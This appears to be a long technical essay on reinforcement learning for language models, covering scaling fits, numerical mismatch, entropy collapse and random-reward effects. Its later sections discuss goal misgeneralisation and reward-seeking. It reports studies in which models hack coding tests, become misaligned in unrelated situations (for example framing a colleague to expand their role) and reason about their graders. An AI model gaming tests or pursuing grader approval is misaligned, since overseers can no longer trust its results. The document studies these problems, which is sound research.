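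A recipe with a lower ceiling can still perform better at first. For example, a recipe with a ceiling of 0.52 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours would reach 0.476 at 2,000 GPU-hours, compared with 0.455 for the run above. The two curves cross at about 2,500 GPU-hours, and by 8,000 the recipe with the lower ceiling reaches only 0.517, compared with 0.592. A team that chose between them from a short test would therefore pick the recipe that performs worse in a long run.

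Changes to the ScaleRL set-up moved the fitted values as follows. The midpoints are in GPU-hours.

| Run | Midpoint | Exponent | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers (up to 32,000 tokens) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Longer answers and larger batches both slow training but raise the performance a run can eventually reach. The larger model trains faster and can reach higher performance, and it passed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the training compute.

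It is harder to say which ingredient sets the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues removed one ingredient of ScaleRL at a time, nearly all the versions ended within 0.02 of each other and differed mainly in speed. Yet some of the same ingredients had raised the ceiling a lot when added to a weaker recipe. Several ingredients probably protect against the same kinds of instability.

Answers that exceed the length limit are a common cause of instability. Runs typically became unstable when 10–15% of answers were too long. The DeepSeek-style recipe failed this way after about 6,000 GPU-hours, whereas in the 8-billion-weight ScaleRL runs the share stayed below 5% for most of training. The curve describes runs that remain stable, so it can't predict a collapse.

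The best way to allocate compute also depends on how much is available. Khatri and colleagues saw little difference between 8 and 32 answers per problem when the total batch stayed the same. In the *IsoCompute* experiments, Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that the best number of answers per problem grows with the compute available, up to a limit that depends on the base model and the difficulty of the problems.

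### What the curve leaves out

The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so a good forecast applies only to problems of that kind. Performance on other problems can follow a different trend. In the runs with small batches, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving while the held-out pass rate was still rising.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on other kinds of task. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts were accurate in mathematics but less reliable in programming and planning. Success in mathematics was also a poor predictor of the direction of change elsewhere.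 When the Qwen model and a Gemma model from Google were trained on the same problems, their performance moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

They also compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line, in which the pass rate rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute. Up to step 200, the two were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics run followed the straight line more closely, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

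The illustrative run shows how much this choice can matter. A straight line tangent to the curve at its midpoint stays within 1.5 points of it from 1,000 to 4,000 GPU-hours. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the line predicts a pass rate of 0.78, while the curve gives 0.605. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a 2026 study of how pretraining affects later gains, concludes that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably until a run is long enough to approach it.

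A model's score before training doesn't reliably predict its score afterward either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started from two checkpoints of the open model OLMo that both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. With correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, may be more informative. In the study of pretraining, this loss predicted performance after extensive reward-based training more closely than it predicted performance before that training.

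### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Generating answers takes most of the computing time, so large systems use one program built for fast sampling and another that computes the updates. In a typical ScaleRL run, 64 GPUs generated answers and 16 trained the model. Even with the same weights, the two programs can give the same word slightly different probabilities.

Rounding is one cause. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, has only 128 steps between 1 and 2. Two programs can also round at different points, as *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains. If both multiply 1.04 by 3 and return one decimal place, a program that rounds first computes 1.0 × 3 = 3.0, while one that rounds only at the end computes 3.12 and returns 3.1. A language model performs billions of such operations, and the order in which a chip adds numbers also affects the result.

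The theory of policy gradients assumes that the answers come from the policy being updated. If the sampler's probabilities differ from the trainer's, the answers come from a slightly different policy, and training becomes off-policy without anyone having chosen this. The usual correction multiplies each word's contribution to the update by the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{sample}}}$$

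which should be exactly 1 while the two programs hold the same weights. Small errors add up over a long answer. If each word's ratio is off by about 1% in a random direction, the ratio for a whole answer of 10,000 words is typically off by a factor of about 2.7, because the logarithms of the errors accumulate to $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 = 1$. Some answers then count for far too much and others for far too little.

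*FP8-RL* (2026) lists the main remedies. The trainer can cap extreme ratios or ignore the words that cause them. Engineers can make the sampler and the trainer use the same operations in the same order. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each word passes through only a few parts of the network, the sampler can record which parts it used so that the trainer uses the same ones.

Higher precision addresses the cause more directly. Khatri and colleagues raised their ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer, in both programs. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends another 16-bit format, FP16, which has 1,024 steps between 1 and 2, compared with 128 for BF16. According to that paper, using FP16 in both programs virtually eliminates the mismatch. However, FP16 covers a much smaller range of numbers than BF16, so very large and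 very small values need more care.

The 9-point gain from changing only the arithmetic comes from one recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed the same fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe, the 8-billion-weight model did about as well without it, but the larger Scout model did benefit from it. They report that GRPO-style losses are especially sensitive to the mismatch, so the fix matters most when nothing else in the recipe limits the effects of the mismatch.

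An engineer can measure the mismatch before training starts. The sampler generates a few hundred answers, and the trainer recomputes the probability of every word. Both use the same weights, so any ratio other than 1 between their probabilities is due to the software.

### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how unpredictable the policy's next word is:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$$

If four words are equally likely, the entropy is $H = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. If one has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, $H \approx 0.17$. In *entropy collapse*, $H$ falls quickly during training and the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Each group of answers then contains only successes or only failures, so there are no differences in reward for the model to learn from.

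Some decline is to be expected from training that works. For a small change $\Delta\theta_a$ in the weight of each word, the entropy of a softmax policy changes by

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}(\log \pi(a),\, \Delta\theta_a)$$

where the covariance is positive if the words that gain weight are already likely. Suppose two words have probabilities of 80% and 20%. Raising the first word's weight by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.02, and raising the second word's weight by the same amount increases it by about 0.02. A model that is already right most of the time mostly reinforces likely words, so its entropy falls.

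Clipping can speed up the fall in entropy. With the usual limit, the update stops counting a rewarded word once its probability has risen by 20% since sampling. A word at 1% therefore stops counting at 1.2%, while a word at 90% never meets the limit, because its probability can't reach 108%. Many recipes now use a looser upper limit, such as 28%, to give rare words more room. Khatri and colleagues found that, with this kind of loss, the upper limit changed the highest performance training could reach as well as how fast the model improved.

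Raising the sampling temperature is a simpler remedy, but *STARE* (2026) says it only delays the collapse. Entropy bonuses have had mixed results, as described earlier.

Low entropy isn't always a problem. Khatri and colleagues compared two runs with different batch sizes. Entropy fell nearly identically in both, but the run with larger batches did much better on separate benchmarks. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) explains why average entropy is hard to interpret. It can fall because the model has stopped making mistakes, settled on one way of formatting its answers, or lost valid methods. The paper uses the term "harmful collapse" only for a loss of distinct correct methods that comes with worse results over many attempts or on unfamiliar problems.

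Researchers can also count methods, though this takes more work than logging entropy. Cheng, Huang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training, and had a language model describe the method in each answer. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The base model may still use those methods occasionally, since a method it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

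Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss of variety to continued practice on problems the model has already mastered. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, 16 attempts will almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can hardly improve those odds, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model samples most. Their remedy shifts training towards problems where another success would still help. ScaleRL's rule of dropping problems once they reach a 90% pass rate, a cruder version of the same idea, also raised the performance ceiling.

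### Gains from random rewards

All of this assumes that a rise in the pass rate comes from the rewards, but in at least one case most of the rise apparently did not. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned rewards at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and about 24 when they rewarded a common wrong answer.

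On average, random rewards should do nothing. If the reward $r$ is independent of the answer, the REINFORCE update averages

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-b)\,\nabla \log \pi] = \mathbb{E}[r-b]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi] = 0$$

because the second factor is always zero. Individual runs can still drift, since the pushes in different directions don't cancel exactly, and parts of GRPO that REINFORCE lacks can give the drift a direction.

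Researchers have proposed several explanations for the gain:

- *Clipping.* *Spurious Rewards* argues that clipping favours behaviour that was already likely. For this model, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which tends to go with correct answers.
- *Memorised test questions.* Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of them. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
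- *Greater confidence.* *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, and that a more confident model may show more of what it can already do.
- *The state of the starting model.* Mao and colleagues argue that some models have abilities they don't yet use reliably, and that almost any training can bring these out.

Memorisation probably accounts for part of the result on MATH-500. The random-reward gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, and Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorisation inside the Qwen model and the same contamination pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B. On LiveMathBench, which the study treats as uncontaminated, the gains were small, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or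 random.

But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues saw gains on synthetic problems. They compared two OLMo checkpoints, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when the model had begun to learn from more selective, task-focused data. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each of two sets of answers. The earlier checkpoint gained an average of 0.6 points with one set and 2.9 with the other, while the later one gained 4.5 and 13.7. The difference must therefore come from the starting model.

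The largest reported gain, from 13.5% to 80%, came from one run of the later checkpoint, in a set of 16 runs that gained 4.5 points on average. That run accounts for nearly all of the average, and the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards thus sometimes lead to a large improvement but usually don't, at least with those answers.

Another of their experiments shows that training questions may need little content. It replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. The model could not have learned any mathematics from these questions, so training must have made it better at using what it had already learned.

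### Which control run to do

A gain after reward-based training may come from the information in the reward, or from a change that almost any training would have produced. To separate these two causes, a team can repeat the run with the same model, prompts, settings and number of steps, but with rewards that carry no information about correctness.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses three such signals: a coin toss, an inverted reward given only for wrong answers, and a reward for matching the model's own most common wrong answer. The coin toss carries no information about correctness, but the other two push the model away from right answers, so a gain under either of them is even harder to attribute to the reward.

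Shuffling the real rewards within each group would be a better-matched control than a coin toss. If the four answers to the triangle problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the shuffle gives the 1 to one of the four at random. The group's mean and standard deviation stay the same, so the advantages keep their sizes and lose only their connection with correctness.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points. This difference is a better estimate of what correctness added than the full 29.1-point gain, but it is still rough, because the model may have learned some things from correct rewards that random rewards would also have brought out. Both kinds of training need several seeds, because with a spread like the one Mao and colleagues found, a single control run could easily show no effect or a huge one.

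Other explanations need their own comparisons:

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Rewards shuffled within each group | Whether any training would have helped |
| A reward for the answer's layout alone | Whether the model only learned to present its answers |
| The base model with a better prompt or worked examples | Whether the model could already do the task |
| Problems written after the model's pretraining | Whether it had memorised the test |
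| A base model from another developer | Whether the result is peculiar to one model |

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team behind the random-reward result, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu say that papers claiming better reasoning should at least show that the trained model beats its base model when the base model is given ordinary worked examples in its prompt.

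### How the conditions hold in different domains

The domains differ in how well the verifier measures the task and in how often the model earns a reward.

| Domain | Verifier | Chance of finding a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | Rarely accepts a wrong answer, but doesn't check the reasoning | Often good with a strong base model |
| Formal proof | Very reliable, if the formal statement is right | Low on hard problems, with no partial score |
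| Software | Tests can miss faults or reject correct programs | Good for short programs, low for repairs to large projects |
| Long tasks with tools | Usually checks only the final result | Falls with every extra step |
| Open-ended writing | A learned judge, which the policy may exploit | Every answer receives a score |

*Mathematics answers* meet the conditions best overall, and most of the evidence on scaling comes from them. Old benchmarks and Qwen models also make gains harder to interpret in mathematics than in other domains.

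*Formal proof* has a better verifier but a harder search. Partial credit helped the program-proving model mentioned at the start. But in another formal verification project, the held-out reward fell while the training reward rose, so a reliable proof checker doesn't ensure that a model can prove new statements.

Models seem to improve more slowly at programming than at mathematics. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on both together, the fitted exponent was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for programming. These exponents mean that, late in training, each doubling of compute cuts the remaining gap to about a quarter of its size in mathematics and about half in programming. The programming problems were self-contained and had unit tests. Repairs to whole projects are harder, and their tests are often faulty, as the audits of SWE-bench showed. Verma describes trying to train a model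 with 14 billion weights on such repairs. After several attempts the training was stable, but the model didn't learn.

*Long tasks with tools* add other kinds of failure. The model can lose track of its work long before the verifier checks anything, or the attempt can run out of time, as most attempts did when the OpenThoughts-Agent run collapsed. No published curve for such tasks extends close to the 100,000 GPU-hours of the ScaleRL run.

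Open-ended writing has no answer key, so developers use a reward model to score it. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared verifiers with reward models under the same training recipe. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts at a time, either mathematics problems scored by a verifier or chat requests scored by a reward model.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | Arena-Hard (chat) |
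|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6 | 7.7 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 64.2 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 79.4 |

The verifier helped little with chat beyond a certain point. Another model, also trained with a verifier but on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, scored 65.0 on Arena-Hard, a chat test. The verifier doesn't reward the qualities that Arena-Hard measures, so we shouldn't expect more of the same training to produce them.

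The result for mathematics is more surprising. Training on chat, with no answer key, raised the MATH-500 score by 7.6 points, compared with 8.2 for training with the verifier. A good reward model may recognise sound reasoning, or a little training of any kind may have been enough to bring out what the base model could already do. A run with shuffled rewards would help to distinguish these explanations. On AIME, whose problems are harder, the verifier added 6.6 points and the reward model added 4.0, which suggests that correct verdicts matter more when the model can't already do the task.

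The chat scores come from another language model, which may share biases with the reward model. Yin and colleagues adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the most obvious sources of bias, and the chat-trained model still led by 77.0 to 62.8. Style alone is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, but the result doesn't show that people would prefer the model's answers by the same margin.

### What developers publish about leading systems

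The contribution of reward-based training to the leading commercial systems is harder to determine. By company figures that Khatri and colleagues cite, compute for reward-based training rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. Khatri and colleagues also note that OpenAI published no details of how it trained the o1 models. Meta's April 2026 report on Muse Spark, which Cheng, Huang and colleagues cite, gives more detail and shows training scores rising steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps. But training scores don't measure performance on new problems, and the curve doesn't show how much of the rise came from the rewards.

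A finished model's benchmark score reflects its pretraining, worked examples, tools and reasoning time as well as its reward-based training. To isolate the contribution of the rewards, a developer would have to publish the model's score just before reward-based training, measured with the same prompt and reasoning time, along with the compute used and a control run. DeepSeek came closer than most with R1-Zero, for which it reported scores before and after training. The reward-based training took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. The comparison shows how much the whole training stage added, but only a control run could show how much of that gain depended on the rewards being correct.

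## Testing what the trained model has learned to pursue

A control run can show that correct rewards caused a gain, but not what the model learned to do to earn them. For example, the models that applied Pythagoras to every triangle earned full reward in training but failed on triangles without a right angle. In a more serious version of this error, a capable system works towards something its designers never wanted, even though the reward was correct throughout training.

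### Why a correct reward may not be enough

The argument has four steps:

1. Training changes a policy according to how it behaves in the training situations.
2. More than one aim can produce the same behaviour in those situations.
3. Those aims can lead to different behaviour elsewhere.
4. A high training reward therefore doesn't reveal which aim the policy has.

Bayes' rule makes the conclusion precise. For two candidate aims $A$ and $B$, and observed behaviour $D$,

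$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both aims predict the same behaviour in training, the middle fraction is 1, and even a million training episodes don't change the odds. The last fraction depends on which aim the network and the training method make easier to learn. So we can't use reward to distinguish the two aims, but it doesn't follow that the policy probably has the wrong one.

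Training can respond to more than behaviour. The verifier checks only the output, but the update changes the weights that produced it, so two policies that give the same answer for different reasons can change in different ways. This might favour the intended aim or work against it.

Several aims can fit the same training behaviour if the training isn't varied enough to distinguish them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the first agent would go to a door and the second to the furniture.

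The difference never matters if every door the agent meets is red. A policy may also have learned a general skill that carries over to new situations, as DeepSeekMath seems to have done when training on English questions improved its results in Chinese. How often the learned and intended aims lead to different behavior varies from task to task and has to be measured.

### Outer and inner alignment

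Hubinger and colleagues use "optimiser" narrowly, to mean a system that searches internally for whatever scores high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because although its designer searched for a way to keep water in a bottle, the cap itself does no searching.

If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call the network a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. The *base objective* is what training raises, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return. They then separate two problems:

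- *Outer alignment* means making the base objective match what the designers intend.
- *Inner alignment* means making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

A well-specified reward solves outer alignment, at least for the policies that training can reach, but it does not guarantee inner alignment. A mesa-optimiser is *pseudo-aligned* if its objective matches the base objective on the training data but not in general.

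Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as their example from nature. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but humans pursue other things, and some decide not to have children. The researchers offer this analogy mainly as an illustration and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. One difference is that developers can choose the training situations.

Researchers can study this problem without finding a search process inside a network. Hubinger and colleagues also define a *behavioural objective*, the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "motivation" similarly, to mean a model of a system's inputs and outputs that helps predict its decisions. The experiments below test aims in this behavioural sense.

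### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and looks for a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward specifies the task correctly. They trained the agent with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, all of which had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

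"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes an agent trained on a video game, CoinRun, with the coin always at the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skill in the new levels but didn't pursue the intended goal. An agent that dies or gets stuck shows a failure of capability instead.

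The coin had some influence on the agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, which it could touch only by accident, and the real agent missed the visible coin less often.

"Get to the end" could still mean either moving right or reaching the wall. The team distinguished between the two by using a wall that the agent could walk through.

| Situation | Agent that seeks the coin | Agent that moves right | Agent that seeks the wall |
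|---|---|---|---|
| Coin beside the end wall (training) | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end |
| Coin elsewhere in the level | Takes the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the end |
| End wall that lets the agent through | Takes the coin | Walks through the wall | Stays at the wall |

In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going. The critic, PPO's second network for estimating the return, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The policy had learned to move right, even though the critic trained with it on the same correct reward had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall.

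### Varying the coin's position

Adding levels with randomly placed coins to the training set greatly reduced the error, even when they made up only 2% of the levels. Suppose an agent ignores the coin and touches it by accident in 30% of the random levels. It misses $0.02 \times 0.7 = 1.4\%$ of the available reward. Its average score is still nearly perfect at 98.6%, but an agent that looks for the coin now earns more, whereas without the random levels both would earn the same.

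Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that the coin's training positions needn't cover the whole level. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also learned to find it everywhere else.

A small amount of variety doesn't always help this much. In another of Langosco's experiments, an agent learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. The team then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. As the region grew, the agent did better on mazes with randomly placed cheese. But it kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted the reward perfectly.

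A network may learn to pursue something other than the intended aim. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. The reward did not determine which choice was right, so a designer who cared about the shape would have had to include examples that separated it from the colour.

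Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. They suggest that keys were easier to learn from because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests. They expect agents in general to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the real one or give more frequent feedback.

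The agents behaved consistently across several seeds, so these results don't come from a lucky run. But the team built the training levels to make the real goal and the substitute coincide, and the networks were small and had no pretraining. The experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen under a correct reward, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens in ordinary training.

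Besides more variety, another possible remedy is to let the agent keep learning on the new levels. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way generalised correctly without receiving any reward information on those levels.

### Does a trained model pursue reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against the assumption that a sufficiently capable agent would learn to pursue the reward itself. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

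Suppose someone trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button that rewards it. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to handle the rubbish. Later the robot learns that the button causes the reward. In Turner's view, it has no particular reason to press the button, because training has strengthened its responses to rubbish but has never strengthened a plan involving the button. If the robot does care about clearing rubbish, it even has a reason not to press the button, since doing so could train it to stop caring.

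Turner argues that training selects for everything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the bin, just as strongly as it selects for high reward. This answers the common objection that selecting for high reward must produce agents that want reward. Convergence theorems don't prove that it must, either. The theorem for Q-learning assumes endless exploration, which would include pressing the button, and no realistic agent explores like that. Turner later limited the essay's scope to policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

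The replies to the essay contain the main counterarguments. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wrote that a policy that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour policies that choose actions this way. Lukas Finnveden added that this needs only small, regular differences between the reward and the task, such as when a model can always do slightly better by working out what a human rater will like. Steven Byrnes replied that other influences, such as regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler solutions), could outweigh a slight advantage in reward. Richard Ngo pointed out that an agent may acquire other goals before training converges.

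The accuracy of the reward matters a great deal here. Suppose reasoning about the grader earns 0.92 on average and simply doing the task earns 0.90. If we treat the two approaches as two responses in the earlier update, with a reset reference policy and $\eta = 1$, each round multiplies the odds in favour of reasoning about the grader by $e^{0.02}$, or by about 22,000 over 500 rounds. If the reward is exactly right and both approaches earn 0.90, the factor is 1 in every round. A correct reward therefore removes one pressure towards reward-seeking, but it adds no pressure against it.

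Christiano objected that Turner's argument about exploration works only if the reward matches the task perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. A well-specified reward with an error-free verifier meets this condition, so Turner's argument is strongest there and weaker for most real training.

Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, thought that earlier paper already made the essay's basic point. Turner disagreed, because the paper still treats reward as an objective, while he sees it only as a means of shaping the network. He has also criticised the division into outer and inner alignment. According to CHAI's summary of that criticism, *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), he objects to the common plan of writing down what we want almost perfectly, training on it, and getting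 the AI to care about nothing else. He argues that every step contains an unnecessary difficulty or assumption.

Later work has added more candidates. *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations* compares predictions that powerful AI systems will pursue reward, have a mixture of habits tied to particular contexts, or pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three are consistent with high reward in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward-seeking is plausible because the goal is simple and needs no extra reasoning about means, and that several similar aims are plausible for the same reason.

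### When mistakes are cheap

A model with the wrong aim does limited damage if someone notices its errors and trains them away in time. Christiano develops this idea in *Low-Stakes Alignment*, where he calls a situation low-stakes if we care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system gives output $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as intended from then on. Let $y_t$ be the actual output and $y_t^*$ the output of an aligned model. After the actual output at step $t$, behaving as intended means giving the aligned output at step $t+1$, so

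$$U_t(y_t) = U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$$

The total loss over $T$ decisions then splits into separate losses, because the terms in between cancel as they did for potential-based bonuses:

$$U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\,[\,U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\,]$$

Each term is the cost of one decision. If the reward measures $U_t$ correctly, ordinary training can reduce these costs directly, on the decisions that actually arise. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, and $k$ the delay, in decisions, before the model has learned from it. When the loss function is convex, gradient descent keeps the total loss to the order of

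$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

If $\rho = 1$ and $k = 10$, the bound on the loss, ignoring the constant factor, is about 1,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions it is about 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. But if a single decision could cause a loss of 10 million, the bound over a million decisions would be about 100 billion, which is too large to be reassuring.

In CoinRun terms, the designer would release the agent into the new levels and keep rewarding it for coins. It would miss many coins at first and then adapt. This works only under certain conditions:

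- *The reward stays correct in new situations and arrives in time.* Christiano accepts that nobody can compute $U_t$ exactly, since people may not learn for years whether a decision was right.
- *Retraining keeps up with the changes.* The model has to learn from new kinds of decision before the errors add up to something serious.
- *No small group of decisions can cause grave or irreversible harm.* Such harm includes corrupting the training process or taking resources out of human control.
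- *Training can find the aligned model about as easily as the misaligned one.* The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the bound has no proof there. Christiano expects something similar to hold, and says that he would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise.

A situation can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano describes a world that deteriorates through thousands of small changes that nobody understands. In that case the reward has failed, because the people who set it can no longer judge what they are rewarding.

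The hardest case is a rare error with very serious consequences. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* concerns models that do well on average but behave unacceptably on some input. If such an input occurs once in a million decisions, a sample of 50,000 will include none about 95% of the time, and continued training then has no such errors to correct. The low-stakes argument is therefore convincing for a system whose suggestions people check and can reverse, but it offers little support for an agent that can delete data or move money by itself.

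### Evidence from language models

A language-model experiment bears directly on the argument only if the reward was correct. If the verifier rewarded cheating, a model that learned to cheat was behaving as the reward specified.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) comes closest to using a correct reward. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by special-casing the wrong one, which counted as a hack. The model hacked 28% of the time when the prompt encouraged it. The researchers then discarded the answers with hacks and trained the model on the remaining 146, with the encouragement removed from the prompt.

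After training on clean answers with the encouraging prompt removed, the model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. It hacked less when trained on the same answers with the prompt left in place. The increase probably occurred because training reinforced the reasoning written before each program as well as the program itself. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them, even though the programs that followed were honest.

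The labels were perfect only in identifying whether a program contained a hack. They didn't cover the reasoning or guarantee that the program was correct. One of ten published samples should count the swaps needed to sort a list of 0s and 1s, but it returns 0 for the list 1, 0, which needs one swap. The method was supervised training on selected answers, with no reward-based updates. The researchers say the result isn't goal misgeneralisation, because the training and test problems came from the same distribution.

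The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. But in every model, removing the encouragement from the prompt led to more hacking than leaving it in. This is fairly good evidence that correct outcomes don't determine what a model learns from its own reasoning. Several readers suggested training on the programs alone, which would test that explanation.

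Other experiments used deliberately flawed rewards. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that models that learned to exploit their coding tests also became misaligned in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) independently reproduced the effect. Jose and Stastny used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which a program could pass by exiting early or hard-coding the expected outputs. They then measured misalignment in unrelated situations, for example by testing whether the model would frame a colleague for a violation to expand its own role.

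Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack. It didn't rise in runs where the models never learned to hack, and models trained with the exploits removed were less misaligned. These comparisons suggest that the rewarded cheating caused the misalignment, not reward-based training itself. They are only weak evidence that a correct reward is safe in general, because the runs were short and covered one narrow task.

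Another of their comparisons is relevant to the argument, even though the reward was faulty. Some runs included a prompt that described hacking as acceptable in this setting. These models also learned to hack, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to hack. Nearly the same rewarded behaviour therefore generalised differently depending on the context in which the model learned it. Jose and Stastny note that another group found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models it tested.

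A model's habits can also come from an earlier stage of training. *Countdown-Code* describes a test environment in which the model can tamper with the tests, and mathematical correctness is scored separately from passing them. Models learned reward hacking from fine-tuning data when as little as 1% of the examples contained it. The reward used in training was exploitable here too.

Evidence on leading commercial models is harder to interpret, because developers don't publish enough to show whether the rewards were correct. OpenAI (2026) reports on its alignment blog that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly, without being prompted, about what their grader will reward. The company's definition of reward-seeking covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other objective. METR, an organisation that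 evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed motivated mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

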